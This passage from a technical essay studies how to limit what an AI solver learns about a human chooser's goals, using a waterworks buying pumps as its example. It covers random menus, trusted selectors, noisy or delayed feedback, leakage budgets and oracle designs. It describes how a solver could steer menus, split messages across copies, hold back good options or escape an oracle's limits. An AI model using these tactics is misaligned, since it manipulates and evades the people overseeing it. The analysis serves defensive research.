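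*Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory* (2024) reports a similar figure for a physics test. Exposure control combined with rules about the mix of topics raised the average error in five-question tests from 0.277 to 0.317. If error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, making up the difference would take about 1.3 times as many. In *Impact of exposure control on the efficiency and score precision*, Lee tested a health questionnaire on physical function. Drawing from the ten most informative questions left the average length at about 4.4 questions, and no question was shown to more than 34% of patients. Lee's abstract contradicts itself about the errors on a companion questionnaire, so it is less useful as evidence about precision.

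These factors are far below the 5 and 28 calculated for random menus at the waterworks, mainly because the tests randomise among only those questions that are already informative. A shortlist has the same weakness if its ranking happens to favour close contests.

Drawing more widely may also lose little accuracy if the test is short. Su, Choe and Chang (2025), in *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing*, gave every remaining question a chance of selection, with higher odds for more informative ones. On a 120-question instrument, a conventional selector used only 8 different questions across its simulated five-question tests, while the random method used nearly all 120. On a 50-question instrument with two possible answers to each question, an answer can give at most one bit of information, so under the paper's formula no question could be more than twice as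 likely to be drawn as another. The draw was therefore fairly close to uniform, yet after ten questions the error was 0.95 with either method.

That error is almost as large as the spread of ability in the whole population, so neither method's estimates were very informative. The result fits the one-weight calculation, in which steering has little advantage at coarse accuracy and more as the range narrows. *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA* applies the same logic to an international school assessment. Its design gives chance the most influence over the early questions, when the ability estimate is poor, and steadily less as the test goes on. A waterworks trying to protect the engineer's goals should instead use the most randomness late, when steering is most useful to the solver.

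The Duolingo English Test offers a more flexible control. *S2A3* (Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues, 2026) selects each question with a probability proportional to its information raised to a power β, multiplied by a Sympson-Hetter weight. With equal weights, β = 0 gives every question the same chance, and a very large β always selects the most informative one. In 100,000 simulated sessions with an exposure target of 1%, the most frequently selected questions appeared in 1.09% to 1.24% of sessions. No simulation ran without exposure control, so the results don't show how much the limit reduced precision.

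A waterworks could use the same formula with quality in place of information, and adjust β to balance the quality of the pumps against the unpredictability of the menus. The Sympson-Hetter weights would be harder to use because, as Han points out, changing even one question requires a new set of weights, and the waterworks has a new pool at every site.

### Random videos in recommendation feeds

Some recommender systems show people random items, because records of ordinary recommendations reveal little about items the system never chose. In *KuaiRand*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) did this for two weeks on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Each time the app recommended a list of videos, it had a fixed probability of replacing one with a random video from a set of 7,583. The published data contain 1,186,059 random insertions for 27,285 users, or about 43 each. The same users received 322 million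 ordinary recommendations over a month that included those two weeks.

Kuaishou has since made random insertion permanent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *ConAlign* a system that occasionally draws a video with equal odds from the full candidate pool and puts it at a random position in the feed. They keep the probability of insertion small to limit the effect on engagement, but don't disclose its value. In a test on 10% of users, a recommendation model trained partly on these data increased daily active users by 0.069%. That figure measures the benefit of training on random videos and doesn't account for any engagement lost by showing them.

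Few direct measurements of that loss exist. *Debias Can be Unreliable* (2024) says that random exposure can severely damage a platform's revenue, but Kuaishou's small share of random videos is clearer evidence that the company considers them costly. The loss at the waterworks may be smaller because every pump in the pool already meets the requirements, although a bad pump is harder to replace than a bad video is to skip.

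*PIE* (2023), a system that shows people videos outside their established interests, suggests how a waterworks could measure what it loses by using random menus. One group of users saw the exploratory videos, but the recommender didn't learn from their responses. Comparing this group with ordinary users separates the effect of seeing the videos from the later benefit of better predictions. Connections between users and video creators rose by 0.55%, so exploration did no harm on that measure. But the system chose exploratory videos to suit each user, and a uniform draw would probably do worse. The waterworks could show random menus at some sites and ranked menus at others, withhold all the picks from the solver, and compare how satisfied engineers are with the pumps a year later.

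Platforms accept this drawback because ratings of randomly chosen items can improve their models, which should worry anyone who relies on random menus for protection. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a set of music ratings in which listeners had rated both songs they chose themselves and songs assigned at random. When tested on random songs, a model trained only on the self-chosen songs ranked a liked song above a disliked one 64.6% of the time. The full method, which also used about 27,000 ratings of random songs, reached 68.4%. Random menus slow down a solver that would otherwise steer people's choices, but the solver can learn more from them than from a fixed ranking. If the waterworks has been showing only the cheapest acceptable pump, switching to random pairs will give the engineer more choice and the solver a more informative record.

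## Selection by a separate trusted process

A random draw limits the solver's control partly by ignoring how good the designs are, so the engineer ends up with worse pumps. A separate selection process can take quality into account. The solver only submits its pool of designs for a site. The selection process then measures the designs, puts a few on the menu, shows them to the engineer and stores the choice record. The solver learns only what that process sends back, which may be nothing.

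### What the selector looks at and who runs it

The safest inputs are figures the selector calculates itself, such as a pump's price from its parts list and its failure rate from a simulation. If the selector reads the solver's own scores or descriptions, the solver can change them to influence the menu. If it reads the choice record, its menus will reflect the engineer's goals, and anyone who sees the menus can learn about her.

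Code that sorts designs by price takes a few lines, and an engineer can check it in a minute. But the waterworks also has to trust the simulation that produces the failure rates, which may run to thousands of lines. A solver that searches millions of designs may find one that scores well only because of an error in the simulation, even if the solver has no information about people.

The company that built the solver has the skill to maintain the selector, but it also wants its designs to sell. The waterworks doesn't have this conflict of interest but may lack the skill, so it might hire an outside testing firm. Whoever maintains the selector has to keep the solver and its copies from writing the selector's code. They should also avoid changing the rule after each rejected menu, because a solver that can observe the rule could use the changes to learn what the engineer disliked.

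### A selection architecture tested on financial tasks

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, at the bank Santander's AI lab, built and tested a selector for AI agents in finance. They define *selection power* as an agent's ability to influence outcomes by shaping the set of options, controlling which ones people see and framing the reasons for each. An agent can obey every rule about its actions and still steer the result by leaving options out. They call this *cosmetic alignment*, because the logs, explanations and audits all look fine.

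Their architecture works in four stages:

1. A program with no goals and no memory between tasks takes more candidates than it needs from a predefined list and freezes the set.
2. The agent scores every candidate for usefulness, risk and stability, and writes reasons for and against each. It can't add or remove candidates.
3. The *governed reducer*, which the agent can't override, removes candidates that break hard rules and evens out scores that are too spread out. It drops candidates that others beat on every score, caps the number from each category and applies minimum scores. A lottery with committed randomness picks from the rest.
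4. A *presentation gate* checks the reasons. Each candidate needs at least one argument on either side, and disclosures such as its risks have to match the source data. If something is missing, the gate blocks the output.

Every component also reports whether it is working normally. Repeated or severe problems trip a *circuit breaker*, which slows or stops the output until a person has reviewed it.

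The tests included five tasks each on fraud detection, payment system monitoring and quarterly business reviews. The candidates were financial AI agents, described by features such as risk and response time. The researchers ran the tasks without manipulation and with five kinds of manipulation of the agent's scores and reasons. They then repeated the tests with parts of the architecture switched off or made stricter. The table gives the averages for the full architecture.

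| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Selection risk index | the favourite's chance of appearing on the menu, minus 1/n for a menu of n | 0.814 |
| Framing entropy | variety in the reasons given | 1.617 |
| Governance debt | share of runs with no recommendation or a blocked one | 0.011 |
| Quality degradation visibility | share of quality drops that raised an alarm | 1.000 |
| Attack success rate | share of manipulated runs that biased the menu without triggering a block | 0.453 |

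De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz conclude that the architecture stops an agent from guaranteeing an outcome, although outcomes remain concentrated on a few favourites. The figures only weakly support the first claim. At face value, an index of 0.814 means the favourite appeared on more than 81% of menus, which is close to a guarantee.

The index may also be an artefact of too few runs. The published rates are consistent with running each task once in each condition, which would mean one blocked run in 90 and 34 successes in 75 manipulated runs. In a single run, every candidate on the menu has an observed frequency of 100%, so the index for a menu of n candidates is 1 − 1/n whatever the selector does, or 0.80 for five candidates and 0.83 for six. The paper describes its probabilities as indicative.

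The alarm score was a perfect 1.000 in every configuration, but it covers only the quality drops that the system detected. The effect of a stricter gate was clearer, since requiring one more disclosure, a model version number, blocked every run.

The paper doesn't provide a slow-down factor because it measures influence over which options people see, not how fast an agent could reconstruct their goals. It also doesn't test an agent that composes the menu alone, and it includes no human choosers. Its threat model lets the agent adapt to the outcomes it observes, and the architecture doesn't limit those observations.

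The waterworks could still adopt the frozen pool, the code outside the solver's control and the practice of blocking faulty output, but it should be stricter about the reasons the engineer sees. A solver that writes its own sales arguments could offer similar pumps at many sites and vary only the arguments, to learn which ones persuade the engineer. A selector that writes every description from its own measurements, in a fixed format, prevents this, while requiring an argument on each side does not.

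### Scores, filters and learned selectors

The simplest selector ranks designs by a score that anyone can recompute, such as total cost over twenty years including expected repairs. Someone has to decide how much a breakdown costs, so the formula contains part of the engineer's goal as a number. This can be an advantage, because the waterworks knows exactly what the formula reveals about that goal.

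A filter that removes dominated designs needs less information, only that cheaper, quieter and more reliable pumps are better. One pump *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every attribute and better in at least one. The filter never removes the engineer's favourite unless she cares about an attribute that isn't listed. But it removes few designs when there are many attributes. If the attributes vary independently, about 3 of 16 designs survive with two attributes, 7 with three and 12 with five.

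The filter also makes menus more informative. With two independent attributes, one pump is better on both in half of all random pairs, and the solver learns nothing when the engineer picks it. The filter removes these pairs, so every remaining pair involves a trade-off.

Worse, the filter can give the solver back control over which candidates humans see, just as removing near-duplicates can. The solver can determine which two pumps remain by submitting them with fourteen slightly inferior versions, which the filter removes. Requiring a minimum number of survivors wouldn't exclude a pool in which cost and reliability rise together, because every pump in it would survive.

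A learned selector can capture preferences that nobody has been able to write as a formula. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, built one to protect the privacy of people whose choices train language models. They trained only a reward model on these choices, adding noise so that no single record could change it much. The reward model then re-ranked responses from a language model that never trained on the choices.

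The language model is the solver and the reward model is the selector, the same division of labour as at the waterworks. In tests with a small Gemma model, the method did better than earlier private methods at every level of privacy. Adding the noise to the language model can make its responses worse, whereas a noisy selector only chooses less well among responses of unchanged quality.

### The human model moves to the selector

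A selector can't reliably choose what the engineer would like without some representation of what she likes, and the better it chooses, the more complete its model of her is. Separating the selector from the solver therefore moves the knowledge of her goals into the selector but doesn't remove it.

Separating the selector from the solver can still reduce the danger that Kumar and Garrabrant described, in which a search finds bad plans that look good. The selector chooses among sixteen designs, while the solver may search through billions. Suppose one acceptable design in a thousand looks good to the engineer but is bad. If the solver has no information about her, a pool of sixteen contains such a design only 1.6% of the time, and the selector can't create one. A solver with the selector's information about her could search for such designs directly.

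This protection fails if the solver can observe what the selector does. A menu of two from a pool of sixteen is one of 120 possible pairs, so a learned selector's choice can carry up to 6.9 bits about the engineer's goals. The engineer's response to that menu carries at most 1.6 bits. The selector can also run continuously, so a solver with free access could submit a thousand test pools overnight. The waterworks therefore has to hide both a learned selector's menus and the engineer's picks from the solver.

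Another risk, Kumar and Garrabrant warn, is that a stored model that accurately encodes people's values becomes a target for outsiders who could gain by manipulating it. Their preferred arrangement would also exclude a learned selector, because they want people, or systems that don't model people, to turn useful tasks into well-specified technical ones.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a solver that would fit this arrangement. Developers would train it only on science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that it isn't modeling anything else. That check can't work for a learned selector, because the selector's task is to predict a person's preferences.

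The waterworks can limit which decisions depend on the selector. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that handing every possible decision to an AI system makes sense only if its values are nearly the same as one's own. Handing over a limited set of decisions can be worthwhile under weaker conditions. The waterworks might use a learned selector to compose menus for routine sites, where a bad pump is easy to replace, and use a checkable score for hospitals.

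### What the solver learns afterwards

The waterworks also has to decide what to tell the solver about the result. It could report the menu and the engineer's choice, only the chosen design, only whether the engineer accepted a design, or nothing.

Suppose the selector draws two designs at random and the engineer makes no errors. The table shows how much each report reveals about w, in bits per site, for two ways of loading the pool. The mixed pool again contains eight copies of a sturdy pump and eight of a cheap one, and the engineer always accepts one of them. The uniform pool contains sixteen copies of one pump, and she either buys it or keeps the old one. In both cases, the solver thinks her two possible answers are equally likely.

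| The solver learns | Mixed pool | Uniform pool |
|---|---|---|
| the menu and the pick | 0.53 | 1 |
| the winning design | 0.22 | 1 |
| accepted or rejected | 0 | 1 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 |

Hiding the losing design helps with the mixed pool, because the solver can't tell whether the sturdy pump won a comparison or was the only kind on the menu. It then needs at least 31 picks to find w to within 0.01, compared with about 13 when it sees the menus. But reporting only acceptance or rejection doesn't protect against the uniform pool. The solver can test one pump against the old one at each site and find w in seven decisions. The waterworks would probably notice, since the engineer would reject about half of these menus.

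Another option is to falsify some of the reports. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) describes *randomised response*, which reports the true pick with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and the opposite one otherwise. A smaller ε means more noise. The engineer still gets the pump she picked, so the noise doesn't affect that site. The noise has the same effect on a steering solver as if the engineer erred at a constant rate.

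| ε | True reports | Steered choices needed | Slow-down factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | 100% | 7 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 24 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 152 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 3,700 | about 530 |

*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) proves that the noise adds an estimation error of at least order √(d/n) / (e^ε − 1) for d weights and n choices. When ε is small, halving ε quadruples the number of choices needed for the same error. But the method was designed to hide individual answers, and the engineer's goal affects all of her answers, so the solver can average out the noise with enough reports.

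Delaying and combining reports gives limited protection. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among options but sees only sums of earlier rewards and isn't told which choice earned what. If the learner knows the average delay, its total losses rise by only an additive amount.

A yearly total could reveal just as much at the waterworks. Suppose the solver loads its pools so that the year's twenty menus test thresholds of 1/21, 2/21, and so on up to 20/21. The number of times the engineer picks the sturdier pump equals the number of thresholds below w, so the total narrows w to a range 0.048 wide. If the solver spreads the next year's thresholds across that range, it narrows w to a range 0.0023 wide. Yearly totals therefore delay the solver, which needs forty picks instead of seven, or two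 years instead of about four months.

Giving the solver no feedback prevents all of this, but the solver then can't learn to make designs the engineer would like better. The selector can compensate only if the pool already contains such designs. If one in a hundred acceptable pumps suits her very well, a pool of 16 has a 15% chance of including one, and a pool of 300 has a 95% chance. The waterworks can make up for some of the missing feedback by using more computing power to generate a larger pool, provided the selector can recognise the right pump.

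Experiments with language models suggest that the loss from missing feedback varies. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, collected responses that users had complained about and had a stronger model write new ones. A reward model that was given the complaint preferred the new response to the original 81% of the time when the stronger model was given only the user's request, and 89% when it was also given the complaint. But in a direct comparison, the responses written with the complaint beat those written without it only 48% of the time. A more capable solver can apparently make up for much of the missing feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found a more consistent benefit from feedback. The GPT-OSS model scored 54.7% with it and 48.5% without it.

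### How later problems reveal earlier picks

A solver that isn't told which candidates were picked may be able to infer this from its next task. Suppose its pool for one site contained a wide, quiet pump and a narrow, noisy one. If the waterworks later asks for a narrow housing for the new pump at that site, the solver can tell which one the engineer chose. If the waterworks instead asks again for a pump for the same site, with a larger budget, the engineer probably rejected the whole menu.

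Chatbot users often reveal information this way. Liu and colleagues labelled the messages in 109 conversations and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback on the previous response, most of it negative. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), when a user is dissatisfied with a response, a model rewrites it using the user's next message as evidence of what they wanted.

The waterworks can reduce the information leak by fixing the order and wording of its problems in advance, or by asking for a housing that fits every pump in the pool, which would cost more. It could also give follow-up work to a different solver, or to a fresh copy with no memory of the earlier pool. Neither could connect the follow-up work to that pool, unless developers later train the copy on both tasks.

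Information can also return to the solver through its developers. If they test eight versions each year and keep the one whose pumps engineers accept most often, their decision passes up to three bits a year to the next version, even if no version receives a pick. This is little compared with the twenty or more bits that a year of individual reports could carry, but developers who compare thousands of versions would pass on more.

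### How much a self-interested solver can cost

A selector can choose only from what the solver submits, so a solver with its own aims may find good designs and hold them back. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) analyzes how much someone loses by delegating a search to an agent with different interests. In its model, the agent examines n candidates and proposes one. The person who delegated the search sees only that candidate and can accept or reject it.

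Someone who delegates a search can follow a simple rule that provably secures at least half of what she would get on average by examining all n candidates herself. She accepts any proposal worth at least θ to her, where θ is the median value of the best candidate, so the best candidate passes half the time. If the best candidate is often worth exactly θ, she may have to accept only proposals worth more than θ.

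The proof splits her payoff into θ and any excess over θ. Half the time, at least one candidate passes and she gets at least θ, which contributes θ/2 on average. When only one candidate passes, the agent has to propose it, so she also gets its full excess over θ. For any given candidate, the chance that no other passes is at least one half, so on average she gets at least half of the candidates' total excess. The best candidate is never worth more than θ plus the total excess, so she gets at least half of its average value.

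Suppose the solver at the waterworks finds sixteen designs whose values to the engineer are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 100. The best is worth 94.1 on average. In the worst case, the solver always proposes the acceptable design she likes least.

| Minimum value accepted | Chance that a design passes | Average value to the engineer | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 5.9 | 6% |
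| 80 | 97% | 82.9 | 88% |
| 95.8 (the median of the best) | 50% | 48.8 | 52% |

The median rule leaves the engineer with the old pump half the time, and a lower threshold does much better here. But no rule can guarantee more than half of what she would get on average by searching for herself. Suppose the solver always has a pump worth 1 and has a 1% chance of finding another worth 100, but would rather propose the ordinary one. If the engineer accepts either pump, she always gets 1. If she accepts only the one worth 100, she gets it 1% of the time, which also averages 1. Searching for herself would give her an average of 1.99.

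Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove higher guarantees when the agent's preferences are unrelated to the principal's. The principal can then secure 63%, or nearly 75% if there are many candidates and she can also see how much the agent values its proposal.

These guarantees assume that she knows how many candidates the agent examined and how their values are distributed, and that she can verify the proposal's value. They also assume that the candidates' values are independent of each other, which is not true if the solver chooses where to search. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, note that with a single agent, no rule can guarantee any fixed share without knowledge of the distributions. They also report that the achievable share approaches 100% when many agents with similar sets of options compete.

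The guarantees are weaker when checking is difficult. Suppose the engineer can't verify values and has to rule out whole types of design in advance. *Simple Delegated Choice* (2024) shows that setting a threshold on how strongly the agent favours each type secures at least a third of the value that the best rule for excluding types would. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) shows that the engineer can secure the same fraction of the best available rule's value when each check costs money but delegation is free.

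*Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to several picks at once. It gives an example that could describe an engineer choosing two pump designs for a station. Two safe designs are worth 1 each to her. A third, which the solver likes least, is worth 12 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. If she accepts any pair, the solver always proposes the two safe designs, and she gets 2. If she accepts at most one safe design, the solver adds the third whenever it is worth 12, and she gets 4 on average, compared with 4.75 if she chose for herself.

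Rules of this kind guarantee half of the best average value under limits such as a maximum number from each category, even if the solver knows every value in advance. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) raised the guarantee from 11% to 41% for a wider class of limits, which includes fixed budgets, and proved that no rule can guarantee 48.2% for that class.

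All this work aims to secure good outcomes rather than to conceal the engineer's goals, which an acceptance rule based on her values can reveal. Suppose the selector accepts any pump for which w × reliability − (1 − w) × cost exceeds a fixed number. A solver that can submit test designs and see which ones pass could use binary search to find the lowest acceptable reliability at a low price and again at a high price. The difference between the two gives the exchange rate between reliability and cost, so about fourteen tests would reveal w to within roughly 0.01 before the engineer had seen a menu. Separate limits on price and failure rate reveal only those limits, but they also reject a pump she would have loved if it is slightly too expensive.

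## Caps on menu size and on the number of queries

The waterworks can cap how many pumps the engineer sees at once, or how many of her picks the solver ever learns about. Neither cap needs a selector, a ranking or a sealed random number. A cap on menu size does little by itself, but a cap on picks can do much more, provided the waterworks counts every route by which her choices reach the solver.

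### How little a smaller menu hides

A pick from k options has k possible outcomes, so it carries at most log₂ k bits. A solver can reach this maximum by choosing pumps that divide the range of w evenly. Suppose a menu has three pumps, with costs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. An engineer who makes no errors picks the cheapest pump if w is below 1/3, the most reliable if w is above 2/3, and the middle one otherwise, so her pick narrows w to a third of its range.

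Each pick from a menu of ten well-chosen pumps cuts the range to a tenth, so two picks find w to within 0.01. The table compares menu sizes for an engineer who makes no errors. For the random menus, every pump is assumed to be the favourite at some value of w, so a menu of k pumps contains k − 1 random thresholds.

| Pumps on the menu | Most bits per pick | Steered choices | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
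| 10 | 3.32 | 2 | 22 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 198 |

If the menu is cut from ten pumps to two, a solver that steers what goes on it needs five more picks, which takes three months at a waterworks that buys twenty pumps a year. With random menus, the same cut makes the solver wait nine times as long. This is because steered picks multiply the number of ranges the solver can tell apart, while random thresholds only add to it.

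Rejecting every candidate also counts as an option. If the engineer can keep the old pump, a menu of two new pumps has three possible outcomes, and five steered choices are enough.

The engineer's errors when pumps are close in value remove most of the remaining effect of the cap on menu size. Under the logit model, each pump's value changes at its own rate as w changes. The Fisher information from a pick is the variance of these rates across the menu, weighted by the chance that the engineer picks each pump. For a given highest and lowest rate, this variance is greatest when she is equally likely to pick either of the pumps with those rates and never picks one in between. Adding pumps with rates in between therefore can't help a solver that already knows roughly where w lies. At s = 20, such a solver needs about 100 steered choices to reach a standard error of 0.01, whether the cap is two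 pumps or ten.

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, proved a similar result for a learner that knows nothing about the options' attributes. The learner shows k of n items at a time and observes which one wins. It must find an item that would beat the best one with a probability of at least 1/2 − ε, and may fail with probability at most δ. The number of menus it needs grows as (n/ε²) × ln(1/δ) regardless of k, because the extra competition on a larger menu cancels the benefit of testing more items at once. If the person ranks her top m items instead of naming one, the number can fall by a factor of about m. A waterworks that asks the engineer for a second and third choice, in case the first is out of stock, may therefore learn more about her preferences than it would by showing her a longer menu.

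In simulations by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, a learner tried to work out which words people consider positive. Each query asked for the most positive or most negative word on a list, and whether that word was positive or negative. After 1,000 queries, the learner's squared error was only about 20% lower with ten words per list than with two. With four words per list, the learner needed about 700 random lists to reach 75% accuracy, 1.4 times the roughly 500 it needed when the lists were chosen. It needed about 200 chosen lists when the simulated people ranked all four words.

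### Setting a leakage budget

A *leakage budget* is the most that the waterworks allows the solver to learn. Suppose the waterworks wants w to stay uncertain to a width of about 0.1. Placing w in one of ten equal ranges takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so a single pick from ten pumps could use up the budget. With menus of two pumps, a steering solver may see three picks, which leave a width of 0.125. A solver that faces independent random menus may see 18 picks, which leave an average width of 0.1.

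At twenty pumps a year, the waterworks would reach the cap in under two months with steered menus and in about eleven months with random ones. The engineer can keep choosing pumps after that, but her picks must no longer reach the solver.

A cap of 20 picks protects almost nothing if the waterworks doesn't also control the menus. Twenty steered picks narrow w to a range about one millionth wide, while twenty random ones leave an average width of 0.09. A cap limits the number of picks, but the solver's control over the menus determines how much each pick reveals, so caps work mainly in combination with limits on steering. The random menus also have to come from an independent pool. A solver that fills the pool with copies of two pumps gets nearly ten useful picks out of 18 and can narrow w to a range about 0.001 wide.

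With random menus, the width varies a good deal around its average. After 18 choices, it is below 0.05 in about a quarter of cases, because some thresholds happen to fall close to w. To be about 95% sure of a width above 0.1, the waterworks would have to stop after three random choices, no more than it could allow a steering solver. Random menus protect finer details much more reliably. After 20 random choices, there is only a 2% chance that the solver has found w to within 0.01, which takes seven choices with steering. If even a rough estimate of w is dangerous, it is safer to combine the cap with a preset list of comparisons than with random menus, because the waterworks can then choose the final width in advance.

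An engineer who makes errors in close contests reveals less, so the budget could be larger. At s = 20, it takes about 12 steered choices or 60 random ones to learn as much as an interval of width 0.1 provides. But the waterworks can't be sure how decisive she will be, so it is safer to base the budget on the count for an engineer who makes no errors.

Adding attributes doesn't increase the budget. Ten weights, each hidden to a width of 0.1, hold about 33 bits in total, but a steering solver could use all 33 on the one weight that matters most. The cap has to protect the most sensitive weight, so it stays at three steered choices.

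### Earlier proposals to restrict an AI's answers

Some researchers have proposed capping how much information flows the other way, from an AI system to people. They call a system that can only answer questions an *oracle* and worry that its answers might persuade people to give it more power. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers allowing only "yes", "no" and "undetermined", so that any attempt at persuasion would take much longer. A fuller answer, such as a probability to three significant figures, leaves more room for a hidden message but may save people follow-up questions. Menus involve a similar trade-off. The engineer reveals more by picking from ten pumps than from two, but she is less likely to need a second menu.

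In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) turned this idea into a design with a conditional guarantee. Their low-bandwidth oracle picks from a list of answers that people have judged safe, such as all messages below a certain length. The oracle can't use its answers to escape if nothing on the list would lead to its release and if it optimizes only for the reward for its next answer. Without the second condition, it might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together.

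Two oracles can break the limit in the same way. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could send half of a dangerous message. Neither oracle gains by doing this if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

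The condition on rewards also helps at the waterworks. A menu that splits the remaining range of w in half is useful to the solver only at later sites, so a solver that optimises only for the current site has no reason to prefer it. But anyone who later reads the choice record can still learn as much from the picks as before. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't try to keep their oracle ignorant of people. They suggest that an intelligent enough oracle could work out what its users want without being told, and so answer questions where people recognise a good answer only when they see it.

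Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, comes closer to a budget of zero. Occasionally, a random event hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. The oracle earns a reward only in those cases, so people's reactions never affect its reward. The waterworks could likewise score the solver only on randomly selected designs that go straight to an automatic test bench. The solver would then learn about flow and pressure but not the engineer's tastes, and its designs would lose as much quality as when a selector sends back no feedback.

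### How a budget overruns

Per-person caps fail if several people share a goal. Suppose six engineers apply the same policy on reliability, and the solver may see three picks from each. Those 18 steered choices are enough to narrow the common w to about four millionths. The waterworks has to set one budget for the policy and count everyone's picks against it. If the engineers agree only in part, the solver can still learn what they agree on.

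Parallel copies of the solver are less dangerous if they can't share results while they run. Seven copies that show their menus at the same time must set their thresholds in advance, and their combined picks narrow the range to a width of 0.125. If they work in turn and pass on each pick, the width shrinks to 0.0078. The waterworks can therefore stretch its budget by withholding each batch of picks until all the menus in the batch are final.

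A single solver with memory can do what several copies do one after another. Memory includes any notes, files or stored calculations that carry over from one site to the next. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends resetting an oracle after every run, which rules out some long-term plans. At the waterworks, a reset solver can't continue a halving search because it has no record of earlier picks.

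A reset clears the solver's memory but not the record of choices. If developers later train a new version on old records, it can learn from all the picks together. Ten years of independent random menus contain 200 picks, which narrow w to a range about 0.01 wide. Copies without any memory could reach the same precision with fewer picks if they all followed the same plan, such as using the site number to set the threshold. Ninety-nine evenly spaced thresholds would be enough, and the waterworks would supply those picks in five years. The waterworks therefore has to delete old records or keep them out of training, in addition to resetting the solver.

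Task descriptions can also restore information that a reset removed, for example by listing the pumps that the waterworks already owns. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues more generally that a very capable system could deduce a great deal from any question, and people couldn't tell how much they had revealed. This makes a strict budget in bits hard to guarantee for an advanced solver, even if the waterworks counts every pick.

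Refusals and delays use up the budget too. A rejection with a reason, such as "too noisy", can reveal a preference that no pick would have shown. Timing may reveal even more. If the solver learns on which of eight days the engineer answered, a choice between two pumps has 16 possible outcomes and could carry up to four bits instead of one. People often take longer over close decisions, so a slow answer suggests that w is near the threshold. The waterworks can prevent both leaks by reporting every result on a fixed date and without reasons.

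### The Ladder and hidden test sets

Machine learning competitions have a similar problem with repeated queries. The host keeps the correct answers to a test secret and publishes a score for each set of predictions. Every score reveals something about the answers, so participants can improve their scores without getting better at the task. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which someone submits random guesses, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) reports a trial of a version of this attack on a test with 1,000 secret answers. The score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, although predictions made this way do no better than chance on new data.

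The competition platform Kaggle mainly responded by limiting how often people could submit, and it also rounded scores to five decimal places. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in its published scores could still grow as √(k/n) after k submissions on a test with n answers. Their own method, the Ladder, puts no cap on submissions but limits what the replies reveal:

1. The host compares each new score with the participant's best published score.
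2. If the new score is better by more than a margin η, the host publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, the host repeats the old score.

Scores run from 0 to 1, so a participant's best score can improve by η at most about 1/η times. Knowing when the improvements came and what the new scores were is enough to reconstruct all the replies. Blum and Hardt show that this information takes at most (1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits. With η = 0.01, that is about 1,900 bits for a thousand submissions and 2,900 for a million. Because the total grows slowly, the error stays within the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for any strategy the participant uses. No method can guarantee an error below the order of (log k/n)^(1/2).

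The Ladder also did little harm in practice. Blum and Hardt applied a version that sets its own margin to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. Only a few of the top ten places changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. That contest had little overfitting to correct, so it is better evidence that the method does little harm than that it helps. Zheng later found an attack on the same version, in which each submission swaps one pair of predictions.

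Zheng also found that if one participant uses M accounts, the error bound becomes proportional to (M × log k/n)^(1/3), so eight accounts double it. Someone who opens a new account for every submission gets as much information as from an ordinary leaderboard, which is the same problem as with the six engineers. Blum and Hardt offer a more cautious variant that keeps a record for each place on the leaderboard instead of each participant, so it doesn't matter who owns which account.

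A rule like the Ladder wouldn't hide w. If the waterworks told the solver only when a new pump replaced its standard model, the solver would learn as much from silence as from a rejection. The Ladder works because the secret it protects, the test set, is very large. By Zheng's estimate, scores accurate to 0.01 need about a million test answers, and 1,900 bits reveal only a small part of them. Finding w to within 0.01 takes less than seven bits, so the waterworks needs a hard cap.

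### The effect of smaller menus on people's choices

If the waterworks draws menus at random, a small cap greatly lowers the average value of the best pump on the menu. With independent, normally distributed values, the best of ten random pumps averages 1.54 standard deviations above the pool's mean, compared with 1.16 for the best of five and 0.56 for the best of two. Using a good ranking to choose the menu avoids most of this loss, and a smaller menu can then lead to better decisions than a full one.

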